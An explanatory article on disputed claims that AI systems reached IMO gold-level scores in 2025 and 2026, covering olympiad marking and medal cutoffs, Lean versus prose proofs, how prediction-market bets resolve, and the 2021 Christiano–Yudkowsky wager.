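# Did an AI win olympiad gold? Disputed claims and the bets that depended on them

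## How olympiad gold is awarded and how such bets are settled

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries write proofs for six hard problems. From 2021 on, researchers, forecasters and traders staked money and reputation on when an AI system would score well enough for a gold medal. The AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind each claimed such a score in July 2025, and two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores a year later. People disputed whether these claims counted, because the systems did not sit the exam as students do and because the outcome of a bet depends on its exact wording. Most of the arguments go back to the contest's rules, so this section starts with them.

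### The exam

The first IMO took place in Romania in 1959, with seven countries. In 2025, 630 contestants from 110 countries took part. Each country sends up to six students, who compete as individuals. According to the IMO's summary, they must be under 20 and not yet at university.

The exam takes place on two consecutive mornings, with three problems and four and a half hours each morning. Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, students may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators, computers or communication devices. They can send written questions to the Jury (the body of team leaders that runs the contest) only during the first half hour. They write in their own language, and their team leader translates the problems beforehand.

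The problems are supposed to be new. Countries send in proposals, a committee in the host country picks a shortlist, and the Jury chooses the final six a few days before the exam. Everyone who has seen them must keep them secret until the second paper is over. The planned order from easiest to hardest is usually 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that problems 1 and 4 might be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while even professionals sometimes fail to solve 3 and 6.

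Each of the six problems is worth a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so the maximum is 42. Markers award the points for proofs. If a problem asks for a number or a formula, a student who gives the right answer without proving it gets at most 1 point. Markers give little partial credit in general. One British student in 2025 scored 7, 7, 3, 6, 0 and 0, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025). The total of 23 points earned a bronze medal.

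### Coordination

The IMO calls its marking process coordination, and it is closer to a negotiation than to ordinary exam marking. Before the exam, the Jury approves a marking scheme for each problem, which sets out what typical pieces of progress are worth. After the exam, each team's leader and deputy leader read their own students' scripts, and coordinators, who are markers provided by the host country, read the same scripts separately. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy to try to agree on a mark.

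Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, says that leaders make the best case they can from their students' work. If a leader and the coordinators can't agree on a mark, the decision passes to the problem captain, who oversees that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. The host country's coordinators would otherwise be marking their compatriots, so the leader and deputy from the country that proposed the problem mark the host's students instead.

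This marking process exists mostly for consistency, so that two students from different continents who leave the same gap in the same argument lose the same number of points. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* stresses that marks come from confidential marking schemes, input from leaders and discussion with other coordinators and problem captains. An AI system has no team leader to argue its case. An expert who reads a single proof alone can say whether it is correct, but has much less to go on in deciding whether to deduct one point or three for a small gap.

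### Where the gold line falls

Nobody knows the score needed for a gold medal until the marking is over. Under the regulations, no more than half the contestants should get a medal unless two thirds of the Jury approve, and golds, silvers and bronzes should be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one twelfth of contestants, or 8%, should therefore get gold. But many contestants have the same score, so the Jury has to choose between a cutoff that gives too many golds and one that gives too few.

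Since 2015, the Jury has debated and voted on the numbers of medals without seeing which scores they correspond to, to make it harder for leaders to vote in their own students' interest (Myers, 2026, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*).

The IMO's *Results* give these figures for the two years that matter most here:

| Year | Contestants | Gold medals | Gold cut-off | Silver cut-off | Bronze cut-off |
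| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 609 | 58 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
| 2025 | 630 | 72 | 35 | 28 | 19 |

The gold cut-off varies widely from year to year. It was 24 points in 2021, while in 1987 only a perfect 42 earned gold. Four complete solutions, worth 28 points, were enough in three of the ten years before 2025 (2015, 2017 and 2021). In 2024 the cut-off was 29, and Google DeepMind's systems scored 28. The Jury could reasonably have chosen a different cut-off that year. Myers tested several formulas for setting the boundaries against the Jury's past decisions, and some of them would have set a higher cut-off in 2024, giving 46 golds instead of 58.

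Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" because the gold cutoff depends only on how the students did, and students and AI systems find different problems hard. If a year's problems were easy for AI systems but hard for students, an AI could win gold easily, and the reverse is just as possible. That seems right, and it is a reason to care more about which problems a system solved than about its medal, though the bets were mostly about the medal.

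The 2025 gold cutoff was 35 points, the score for five perfect solutions and nothing on the sixth problem. Three of the six British students scored exactly 35 and took gold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind claimed the same total, also without solving problem 6. Losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant 34 and a silver, so the choice of marker could in principle decide the colour of the medal, even if everybody agreed that the proofs were basically sound.

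The exact gold cut-off matters less for 2026, because the AI claims at issue were for 42 out of 42, which meets any possible cut-off. The Jury awarded 55 golds that year, by Myers's count.

### Why an AI's gold is a score

No AI system can win an IMO medal, because medals go only to contestants, who must be students of the right age on an invited country's team. Computers are also banned from the exam room. At the 2026 contest, deputy leaders could ask to sit the paper, but they would not count as participants, so even a perfect score of 42 would not earn them a medal.

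"Gold" in a company's announcement therefore has to mean a total at or above that year's cut-off on that year's problems. In 2025, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that Google DeepMind had earned 35 points, "a gold medal score", but he did not say that it had won a medal. Google released his statement, and Dawn (2025) reprinted it.

Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* also quoted him as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind such results, including the amount of computing. Invigilators time and supervise students, and coordinators then mark their scripts, so a student's medal certifies both the proofs and the conditions. Coordinators can also mark an AI's proofs, but the IMO has to take the company's word for the conditions.

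### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

The AI systems in this story produced two very different kinds of proof.

Students write natural-language proofs, which are ordinary prose with formulas. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a student can write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number, so it is even. A reader who knows what the words mean decides whether the steps are correct. Proofs of olympiad problems are far longer, and the reader must also decide how many points to deduct for any missing step.

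Lean is a programming language in which one can write both a mathematical statement and its proof, so that a computer can check the proof. With the help of Lean's main library of existing mathematics, the toy example fits on one line:

`theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := ha.add hb`

The part before `:=` is the statement that if integers *a* and *b* are both even, their sum is even. The part after it is the proof, which here just applies a result already in the library. A small checking program verifies that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. If a step is missing, the check fails, with no partial credit such as 5 points out of 7.

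With a Lean proof, no marker has to judge whether the argument is valid, but the computer cannot check that the Lean statement matches the problem the IMO set. If someone drops a condition by mistake while translating the problem into Lean, which is called formalization, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person who knows both the mathematics and Lean therefore has to write the translation or at least check it.

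Google DeepMind's 2024 entry was formal, with AlphaProof working in Lean and AlphaGeometry 2 handling geometry in its own specialised language. AlphaProof's most striking result was a proof of problem 6, which almost no student solved. Epoch AI looked at how it had done this and was not very impressed. The task is to prove that a function with one given property must also have another. A human would build up general facts about the function, but AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had what amounted to a long case-by-case analysis. The IMO's guide for markers contained seven solutions to the problem, and none resembled AlphaProof's. The proof was still correct, and points are awarded for correctness.

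The 2025 entries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in prose. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, an online commentary on the two results, described Google's proofs as polished enough for a textbook and compared OpenAI's to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who mutters reassurances. A complete argument is not supposed to lose points for style, but style affects the marking. One reply to the IMO coordinator's post pointed out that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to grade, whereas coordinators have to work through a messy or unusual one to check whether it is valid and how big any gap is.

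### How a forecast question pays out

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts on future events. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 30 cents, a buyer risks 30 cents to gain 70, which is a good deal only for someone who thinks the chance is above 30%. People who think it is lower sell, and the price ends up as a rough estimate of the probability. Fees, a shortage of traders and the cost of tying up money for years can pull the price away from what people believe.

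Private bets use the same arithmetic, expressed as odds. Someone who stakes $10 against another person's $90 breaks even on average if the event they are betting on has a one in ten chance. Some forecasting sites don't involve trading. Metaculus, for example, asks people for a probability and scores them once the answer is known.

The resolution criteria are the written terms that define which outcome counts as Yes. The resolution source is the person, body or website relied on to settle the question under those terms. In every case, somebody has to declare the answer. On Manifold, where traders mainly use a play currency, the person who wrote the question normally does this. On Metaculus, staff do it. On Polymarket, where traders bet real money in cryptocurrency, a user proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. If others keep disputing the proposal, it can go to a vote among holders of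 a separate digital token.

Real money gives traders more reason to research a question before they bet and to dispute its wording afterwards. With play money, they mostly lose pride and reputation. That can be enough to start a long argument, but the question-writer can settle it with a judgement call without anyone losing money.

A contract's wording can leave unclear whether an AI's score counts as gold. For example, a hypothetical contract pays out "if an AI system achieves a gold-medal score at the 2030 IMO", and the gold cut-off that year is 33 points. The day after the exam, a company gives its system the six problems, pays three former medallists to mark the proofs, and announces a score of 35, but no IMO coordinator checks the proofs.

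A trader who bought 1,000 Yes contracts at 60 cents argues that she is owed $1,000 because the AI worked on the IMO's problems, its score of 35 was above the gold cutoff of 33, and anyone can check its proofs online. The trader on the other side argues that a score "at the IMO" must be awarded by coordinators, not by three people on the company's payroll. Both readings of the contract are fair. Whether she gains $400 or loses $600 depends on what "at" means, which further study of the proofs can't settle.

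Adding "as marked by IMO coordinators" or "whoever marks the proofs" to a bet's terms would have prevented the argument. Naming a resolution source would also settle it, but the answer would depend on the source. "Credible media reports" would favour Yes because newspapers would print the score the company announced, while the IMO's results pages would favour No because they list only students.

### The claims at issue

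- **July 2024:** Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of six problems for 28 points, a silver-level score, as Google DeepMind (2025) recounted.
- **July 2025:** OpenAI claimed 35 points, a gold-level score, for an experimental reasoning model, as Dawn reported.
- **21 July 2025:** Google DeepMind announced a gold-level score, also 35 points, with official grading.
- **July 2026:** Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, claimed 42 points for dots-note-3.0, which Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported as the first perfect AI score.
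- **22 July 2026:** Huawei claimed full marks for its system Celia, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).
- **July 2026:** The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for each of four more models in a test of his own, with AI agents as the markers, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026).

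## The 2021 wager between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made their wager in November 2021, more than three years before any company claimed a gold-level score. Both men work on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, had been at the IMO in 2008. The bet came out of an online argument about how abruptly AI would advance. Neither expected an AI to win gold by 2025, but they gave it different probabilities. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) lists the final figures as 8% for him and at least 16% for Yudkowsky.

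### From takeoff to theorem proving

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, the transition from AI that is merely useful to AI that transforms the world. Christiano expected a smooth takeoff, with rising investment and a visibly accelerating economy before anything drastic happened. Yudkowsky expected business more or less as usual until a sharp break. He also kept saying that reality surprises people like Christiano. Christiano thought this was nonsense and offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky understood the world better, he should also be better at forecasting ordinary events.

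Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on. Yudkowsky pointed out that both of them would forecast the next few years by extrapolating existing trends where there were any, so they would mostly agree. They discussed machine translation, romantic chatbots and self-driving cars without settling on a bet. Yudkowsky also named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, but Christiano didn't expect that one either.

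Yudkowsky said he might be the more optimistic of the two about automated theorem proving, and asked Christiano what he expected it to be unable to do within five years. Christiano named the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that could win gold, and said it was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised at all if theorem provers made shocking headlines in 2023 and an AI met the challenge in 2024.

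Christiano put that at about 1%. He soon raised his estimate to 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. After a reader mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, Yudkowsky doubled that figure. He said his probability was at least 16%, and that he would have to look into the matter before saying how much more. He later said he had been reacting to the Metaculus figure and was making no claim about whether Christiano was below 16%.

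Christiano then went through the ten olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020 and asked how a very impressive automated prover would do on each. He thought gold unlikely in four of those years and tough but possible in another four, and he could imagine a machine managing it in 2011 and 2015. These estimates were much more favorable to the machine than he had expected. He had underestimated how often four solved problems out of six were enough for gold, and some of the problems that students find hard looked vulnerable to brute force. Developers could also try again every summer until an easy paper came along. He wrote that he felt bad about his 4%, and a reader recalled the remark in *OpenAI Solves Some Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, an online discussion from early 2022. He raised his figure for gold to 8% and kept 4% for something harder.

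### The forecasts as restated in 2022

The occasion for that discussion was a theorem prover from OpenAI that had solved many problems from American school competitions and two from the IMO. At least one participant in *OpenAI Solves Some Formal Math Olympiad Problems* thought that it wasn't a huge breakthrough. Christiano took the opportunity to write down the two sets of forecasts, so that both men had a last chance to change them:

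| Event, at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI built before the contest gets gold | 8% | at least 16% |
| An AI built before the contest solves the hardest problem | 4% | no forecast |

Christiano added the forecast about the hardest problem because he had come to think of gold as a noisy target. He felt confident that the hardest IMO problems, especially one-off puzzles that fit no standard method, would be very hard for machines. But he thought a machine might still win gold in a lucky year by solving geometry and a few mechanical problems.

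Christiano would have liked to choose the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but thought it better to commit to a rule in advance. Under his rule, problem 6 counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics (roughly, problems about counting and arrangements). In either case, problem 3 counts as the hardest instead. In 2024, problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so AlphaProof's proof of problem 6 did not count as solving the hardest problem.

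Some readers thought Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem was too low, and others thought it was too high. One said he would put a higher probability on an AI solving the hardest problem than on it winning gold, because the people who choose the problems don't much care whether a machine would find them easy. His example was problem 3 from 2005, an inequality in three variables that a suitable program could prove in one line. Christiano agreed that this might well be right. He guessed that such an inequality had a 2–3% chance of being the hardest problem in any year, or about 10% over four contests, and that a serious effort would then have a 50% chance of solving it. That gives 5%, already above his forecast, though only if somebody made the effort.

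Another reader, who had won an IMO silver medal and served on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought winning gold would be much easier than solving the hardest problem. He expected that existing methods could already solve most IMO geometry once someone had translated the text into equations. He argued that on the 2015 paper, a program with dedicated tools for a few standard problem types might score 35 points while being far from able to solve problem 6. Christiano found this plausible. He agreed that solving the hardest problem was quite a bit harder than winning gold, but thought that in most years such a program would still face problems it could not solve.

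### Credit instead of money

The two men staked credibility rather than money. Christiano measured it in bits, using standard probability theory. The calculation starts by dividing the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave. This likelihood ratio measures how much an observer should shift trust from the worse forecaster to the better one. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits, and bits from independent bets can be added together.

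If an AI gets gold, the ratio is

0.16 / 0.08 = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit for Yudkowsky.

If no AI does, what counts is the probability each gave to failure, 92% and 84%:

0.92 / 0.84 ≈ 1.095, and log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13, or about 1/8 bit for Christiano.

An observer who trusted the two equally beforehand would therefore favour Yudkowsky 67 to 33 after a gold, and Christiano about 52 to 48 otherwise. The stakes are lopsided because both men thought gold unlikely, so an observer would learn little from a failure about which of them to believe. Each man still expected a slight gain by his own probabilities, averaging 0.04 bits for Christiano and 0.05 for Yudkowsky.

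The reader who set up a Manifold market on the wager translated this into play money. Each man starts with 1,000, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 and Christiano has 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. If not, Christiano has 1,037 and Yudkowsky has 963, a ratio of about 1.08 to 1.

Christiano would have to win nearly eight bets like this to make up for losing one. He knew this and wanted a larger portfolio of bets. He also suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a factor of two if an AI did get gold, and asked him to state a higher probability in advance if so. At 32%, for example, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits if an AI got gold and lost about 0.44 if none did. After posting the forecasts and emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano said he would treat Yudkowsky's prediction as a flat 16%.

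The post originally went further. Christiano wrote that people who had been giving him and Yudkowsky equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much after a failure. One reader called this far too strong, given that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and said he would use multipliers of about 1.05 and 1.005 respectively. He would also want to know details that a yes-or-no bet leaves out, such as the date, since a gold in 2022 should change people's views more than one in 2025.

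Christiano partly agreed. He defended the numbers, saying they follow from treating the two men as competing experts and reweighting them by their results, but he gave several reasons to update less. People already have other evidence about both men, and that evidence isn't independent of this bet. The bet also compares a few hours of each man's thinking, while people want to know whose picture of AI is right. Christiano moved the passage to a footnote and said it was basically unreasonable as a prescription.

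The objection looks right, and the origin of the 16% strengthens it. Yudkowsky doubled a number that a stranger had just quoted to him, so his forecast was only weakly connected to his views on takeoff. Another reader believed that most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%. If so, a gold would have supported the field's views as much as Yudkowsky's. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy. He would have loved to be closer to 50% himself, with Yudkowsky holding the contrarian position.

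### What a gold would mean to each of them

Christiano said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Each change roughly doubles the odds, so he was treating a gold as about one bit of evidence on these larger questions too. He reasoned that a gold would suggest that progress depends on whether people decide to put in the engineering effort, rather than on slow, steady growth in model size. It would also be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. Christiano thought he understood the next few years well enough to be justified in finding a gold surprising, and if he was wrong about that, his error bars were probably too narrow elsewhere.

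Christiano also listed what he would not learn from a gold. He had never worked in theorem proving, and described the bet as mostly a brute test of one intuition about it. He considered it a poor test of extrapolating trends, because there was practically no trend to extrapolate, and of his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

A sudden jump in a neglected field is compatible with Christiano's view of takeoff, which was about areas where a lot of money is already at stake. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in 2021, when he asked whether Christiano would really count a sudden success against his own view, or would explain afterwards that the earlier models had been small and cheap and somebody had simply scaled them up. Christiano answered that he expected a lot of progress from more spending and easy improvements, but still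 not enough for gold by 2024.

Yudkowsky never published a comparable list of updates. In the exchange he treated early success at the IMO as one sign that the world was going his way, and large increases in GDP before the end as a sign that it was going Christiano's. He called this a "pretty bare portfolio". He complained more generally about people who say confidently that something won't happen within five or ten years. He argued that they are right in most years because any given breakthrough arrives in only one of them, and that they keep saying the same thing until shortly before it arrives. He thought people could reliably rule things out about two years ahead, barring the most obvious cases. As an example he recalled asking a gathering of AI experts to name the least impressive thing that definitely couldn't be done in two years. Only one answered, naming Winograd schemas, a type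 of language puzzle that AI systems solved in the third year.

Yudkowsky distrusted forecasts like Christiano's, which gave a probability of less than 4% to an event four years away. Christiano replied that how far ahead he would say no depended on how long and solid a trend he had to go on. He said four years felt relatively short to him in this case because theorem proving had attracted so little investment.

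Christiano said he would make none of these updates if an AI won only silver or bronze, and that Yudkowsky would get no credit for such a result unless he committed to a prediction beforehand. He put the chance of "bronze or silver" at maybe 20%, but admitted he had hardly thought about it. Three complete solutions usually earn bronze, and he believed ordinary automation plus modest progress in deep learning might get an AI about that far, because the problems become much harder after the routine ones. Google DeepMind's near miss in 2024 therefore did not settle the wager, even though it was much closer to gold than either man's forecast would suggest.

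### Two readings of the deadline

Christiano summarised the wager as being about an AI made before the IMO that could get gold "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". The "etc." covers several proposed rules of the IMO Grand Challenge besides its limit of 4.5 hours for each set of three problems. The AI would receive the problems in Lean and have to write its proofs in Lean, with no partial credit, and its developers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest. The organisers called these rules a preliminary proposal and did not develop them much further. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called the challenge "basically an inactive idea from many years ago" and said that its main driver, Daniel Selsam, had lost interest after becoming convinced that informal proofs were the way forward. Christiano and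 Yudkowsky therefore had nobody at the Grand Challenge to ask how its rules should be interpreted.

Yudkowsky had never accepted the rules as they stood. In 2021 he objected to the open-source condition, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because it could make a forecast fail even if somebody had built the AI. He said he would stand by a probability of more than 16% for the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's 2022 post quotes the sentence only up to that point, omitting Yudkowsky's example of what would show the capability, which was an AI solving a set of past IMO problems that it hadn't trained on.

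The two versions give the same result for a system finished in June 2025 that gets gold in July. But suppose a company finishes a system in October 2025, makes sure it has never seen the July problems, and finds that it solves five of them within the time limit. Christiano's forecast would be false because the company built the system after the contest, while Yudkowsky's would be true because the capability existed by the end of the year. The versions also give different results for a system from early 2025 that solves the 2024 problems.

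Christiano could have cleared this up in 2021. He replied that he didn't care about open source either, and that he wasn't very worried about their ability to judge whether a system had overfitted (in effect, learned the test). His reply addressed the open-source condition but not the date, and it may have sounded like agreement with the rest of what Yudkowsky had written.

Traders then had to work out which version they were betting on. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its description quoted Christiano's summary, which referred to an AI made before the IMO. The market's title originally ended in "by 2025", but on 25 July 2024 this changed to "by the end of 2025", which is closer to Yudkowsky's phrase. In early 2025, two traders argued over whether OpenAI's o3-mini could win the bet by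 solving the 2024 paper. Christiano commented on Manifold that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree.

He explained himself much more fully in a long comment on the same market shortly before the 2025 exam, which Epoch AI dated to 15 and 16 July. The comment appears in a copy of the market page from 12 July, when traders put the chance of Yes at 45%. Most of it deals with what he would accept on computing time, translation into Lean, marking and late changes to a system, but he thought the deadline was the largest source of confusion.

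Christiano said that both men had talked loosely about "end of 2025" early in the conversation, before he had looked at any problems or medal cut-offs. When they tried to define something they could bet on, he had used the Grand Challenge's definition with his higher figure of 8%, and Yudkowsky had neither corrected that definition nor offered another. Christiano hoped they would settle on an AI built before the IMO, because that was more precise and would spare them judgement calls about overfitting. He rejected a version in which an AI could attempt any past IMO at any time. He wrote that this was "obviously not what we had in mind" and that he would have given it a much higher probability.

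Christiano's account of his own forecast was well supported, because the forecast had included the words "built before the IMO" since 2021. His claim about what they both had in mind was weaker, since Yudkowsky's original example was a set of past problems. Still, Yudkowsky had more than three years to object to the public summary.

Christiano was willing to accept a compromise that gave an AI until the end of 2025 to solve the 2025 paper. He thought he would have given this looser version 10% instead of 8%. With Yudkowsky at 16%, a gold would then have earned Yudkowsky about 0.68 bits instead of 1, so the dispute over the date affected the score by roughly a third of a bit. Christiano wrote that he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on an attempt late in the year, but that it wouldn't be crazy and would mean the two of them had been predicting different events. He expected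 that the market would probably still pay out on Yes in that case, since either man's word was enough, and he invited Yudkowsky to say how he would judge it. The market resolved to Yes in December 2025, with Christiano's confirmation.

In the same comment on Manifold, Christiano explained why his early numbers had been so low. He called it a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own domain are, made worse because Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with. Christiano had corrected most of the error within a week, without any news about AI, so he didn't think this part of his mistake was really about forecasting AI. He suspected the same bias, and a wish to be consistent, had still kept his final figure too low. But he thought he was in danger of losing mainly because public progress on AI and mathematics over those four years had been near the 90th percentile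 of his expectations.

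## Three views of what should count as gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky's misunderstanding about the deadline was part of a wider argument about what should count as gold. Some people mainly wanted to know what AI systems could do, so they cared about departures from the contest's format only if these could change the answer. Others thought a score meant little unless somebody had set the test conditions in advance. Traders also had to ask whether the event described in their contract had happened, whatever they thought of the achievement.

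### What the system can do

Yudkowsky was thinking about capability when he called the Grand Challenge's open-source condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle", a complaint Christiano quoted in 2022. If he had lost the bet only because a company kept a gold-level system private, the loss would have been no evidence about which man understood AI better.

A trader called AdamK reasoned in much the same way on Manifold in early 2025, when he suggested running OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 paper. If the model scored gold within the time limit and OpenAI confirmed that it had never seen those problems, he would have asked the two men to declare their bet settled, "at least in spirit". He saw no point in making them wait another five months.

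Even to people who care only about capability, a departure matters if it could have let a system score gold without the ability that gold is supposed to show. Keeping the code private doesn't meet that test. Unlimited time does, because, as another trader on Manifold pointed out, an "AI" that just listed the theorems of ZFC (the standard axioms of mathematics) would eventually solve all the problems. That program would need no mathematical talent, though it would take far more time than anybody has. A system that had already seen the solutions could also get full marks by reciting them.

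### Tao's seven changes to the exam

The best-known argument for controlled conditions comes from Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won IMO gold himself. In a July 2025 thread on the social network Mastodon, Tao argued that AI capability varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on what resources and assistance a system gets and how people report its results. He wrote that it is tempting instead to see capability as a single quantity, so that a task is either within reach or not.

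Tao used the IMO as a metaphor. He imagined seven changes to its format, each of which could make the students look better:

- The students get several days for each problem. Someone who would have run out of time after one wrong approach can now try many. Tao added a science-fiction version, in which the clock still shows four and a half hours but an expensive, energy-hungry machine lets months or years pass for the students.
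- The team leader rewrites the problems beforehand in a format that the students find easier. They spend less time working out how to set a problem up, and may start closer to a solution.
- The students can use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants such as Lean, textbooks and internet search. They make fewer slips, catch gaps in their proofs before handing them in, and may find a theorem that does most of the work.
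- All six students work on the same problem and tell each other about partial progress and dead ends. One student's good idea can then help the other five, and nobody has to repeat a failed approach.
- The leader suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student spends too long on a hopeless one. The student still has to write the proof, but gets help with finding the idea, which is often the hard part.
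- All six students give their solutions to the leader, who submits only the best one for each problem. A student who solved only problem 3 can then add 7 points to a total made up mostly of other people's work.
- If nobody finds a satisfactory solution, the leader submits nothing and the team silently withdraws. This doesn't raise any student's score, but it removes the bad scores from the record, so the published ones look better.

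In every format, the students still produce the solutions themselves. But Tao argued that students who might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these formats.

Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect of choosing the best attempt can be. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of solving each of the six problems, and scores 7 or 0 on each. Alone, she averages 12.6 points, well below the 2025 bronze cut-off of 19, and has about a 1% chance of solving five or more. Now suppose six such students work independently, and the leader always recognises a correct proof. The chance that at least one of them solves a given problem is

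1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88.

The team averages 37 points and has about an 85% chance of solving at least five problems, which was enough for gold in 2025. Yet none of the students has become better at mathematics. Real teams would gain less, because if one student can't solve a problem, the others are likely to fail on it too.

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made the same point about AI systems in Scientific American. She wrote that the models often generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest, so comparing them head-to-head with students is not entirely fair. But the leader in Tao's example is an outsider, often a professional mathematician, whereas a model that picks its own best proof must tell a good proof from a bad one, which is also a mathematical skill. The selection therefore counts as help only if a person does it or if one cares about matching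 the students' conditions.

### Why disclosure has to come first

Tao concluded that people should be wary of "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" (quoted in The Sizzle, *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims*, 2025). He meant comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, when the competing teams had chosen their own test methods. He said he would not comment on any self-reported result if the developers hadn't disclosed their method before the competition. He later added that his comments weren't specific to any single result.

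Disclosure beforehand matters because even an honest account of a successful attempt doesn't tell readers how many other attempts failed, or whether the company would have kept quiet about a bad score. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of gold, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will win it, and readers who hear only from the winner will overestimate how good its system is. A company that announces beforehand how much computing it will use, how many attempts it will make and who will mark them has much less room to choose its method after seeing the result. If it then published no result, readers would have reason to suspect a bad score.

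Tao declined to comment, but he was not accusing anyone of reporting false scores. Even when a score is correct and the proofs behind it are sound, outsiders may be unable to compare it with a student's score or another company's.

One of the contest's problem-setters and graders raised similar concerns in *IMO 2025* (2025), writing that tests of AI models on the olympiad should take place in a "scientific and controlled environment", with public parameters and an arbiter from outside the AI companies. The grader endorsed Tao's post and added that the exam changes too much from year to year to allow a perfect comparison between today's models and last year's. Better test conditions wouldn't solve that problem, because the exam would still change.

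The Sizzle also quoted more of IMO president Gregor Dolinar's statement, in which he said the IMO could not validate the amount of computing used, "whether there was any human involvement" or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The IMO therefore couldn't rule out hints, rewritten problems or human selection of the best proof, three of the changes on Tao's list.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called Tao's objections valid but thought they missed the main news. He compared them to "grading the horse's grammar" when the remarkable thing was that the horse could talk. He thought that as long as the systems had no outside tools or internet access, the remaining uncertainties mattered mostly for comparing models within a fairly narrow range of capability.

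Mowshowitz supported this with Tao's own metaphor. He argued that 99.99% of high school students would still almost always score zero, even with every advantage on the list except proof assistants, internet search and hints clear enough to be worth a point by themselves. He also thought it entirely fair for an AI to run many lines of reasoning in parallel, because it can do the same when people use it on real problems. He did not object to a separate category with limited computing for people who wanted one.

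Both men are probably right. Tao was talking about students who are already strong, and help could plausibly take them from bronze to gold. The same help would not bring the ordinary students Mowshowitz had in mind anywhere near a medal. The United States has about 17 million high school students, so his 99.99% leaves out the best 1,700 or so, who include practically everyone with a chance of making the national team. Mowshowitz's point matters more to somebody who wants to know whether AI can now do serious olympiad mathematics. But the bets were about gold, and Google DeepMind's systems had missed the 2024 cut-off by one point, so a bet could be won or lost within the small top group that Mowshowitz set aside.

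Mowshowitz's argument also depends on the systems having had no tools or internet access. He treated this as confirmed, but the evidence was the companies' own word. He accepted that people had to trust OpenAI on many details, but he thought outright cheating was unlikely because someone might expose it and because OpenAI would later have to deliver models that could do what it claimed. That is a reasonable basis for believing that the systems were very good at mathematics, but a much weaker one for a precise comparison, which is what Tao was worried about.

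### What the contract says

Eric Neyman, the trader who disagreed with AdamK about o3-mini, argued for following the written terms. He asked AdamK to imagine that o3 gets gold on the 2024 paper, but no model built before the 2025 IMO gets gold in 2025. Neyman didn't deny that o3's result would be impressive, but he thought it "pretty unambiguous" that the Manifold market should then resolve No, because its description required an AI made before the contest. He bet 10,000 in play money on No during the argument.

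A third trader somewhat agreed with both of them, but worried that Yudkowsky or Christiano might eventually say he had been right in spirit but wrong by the letter of the bet. That answer would be fine between two people staking their reputations, but it wouldn't help resolve a market, which has to pay one side or the other.

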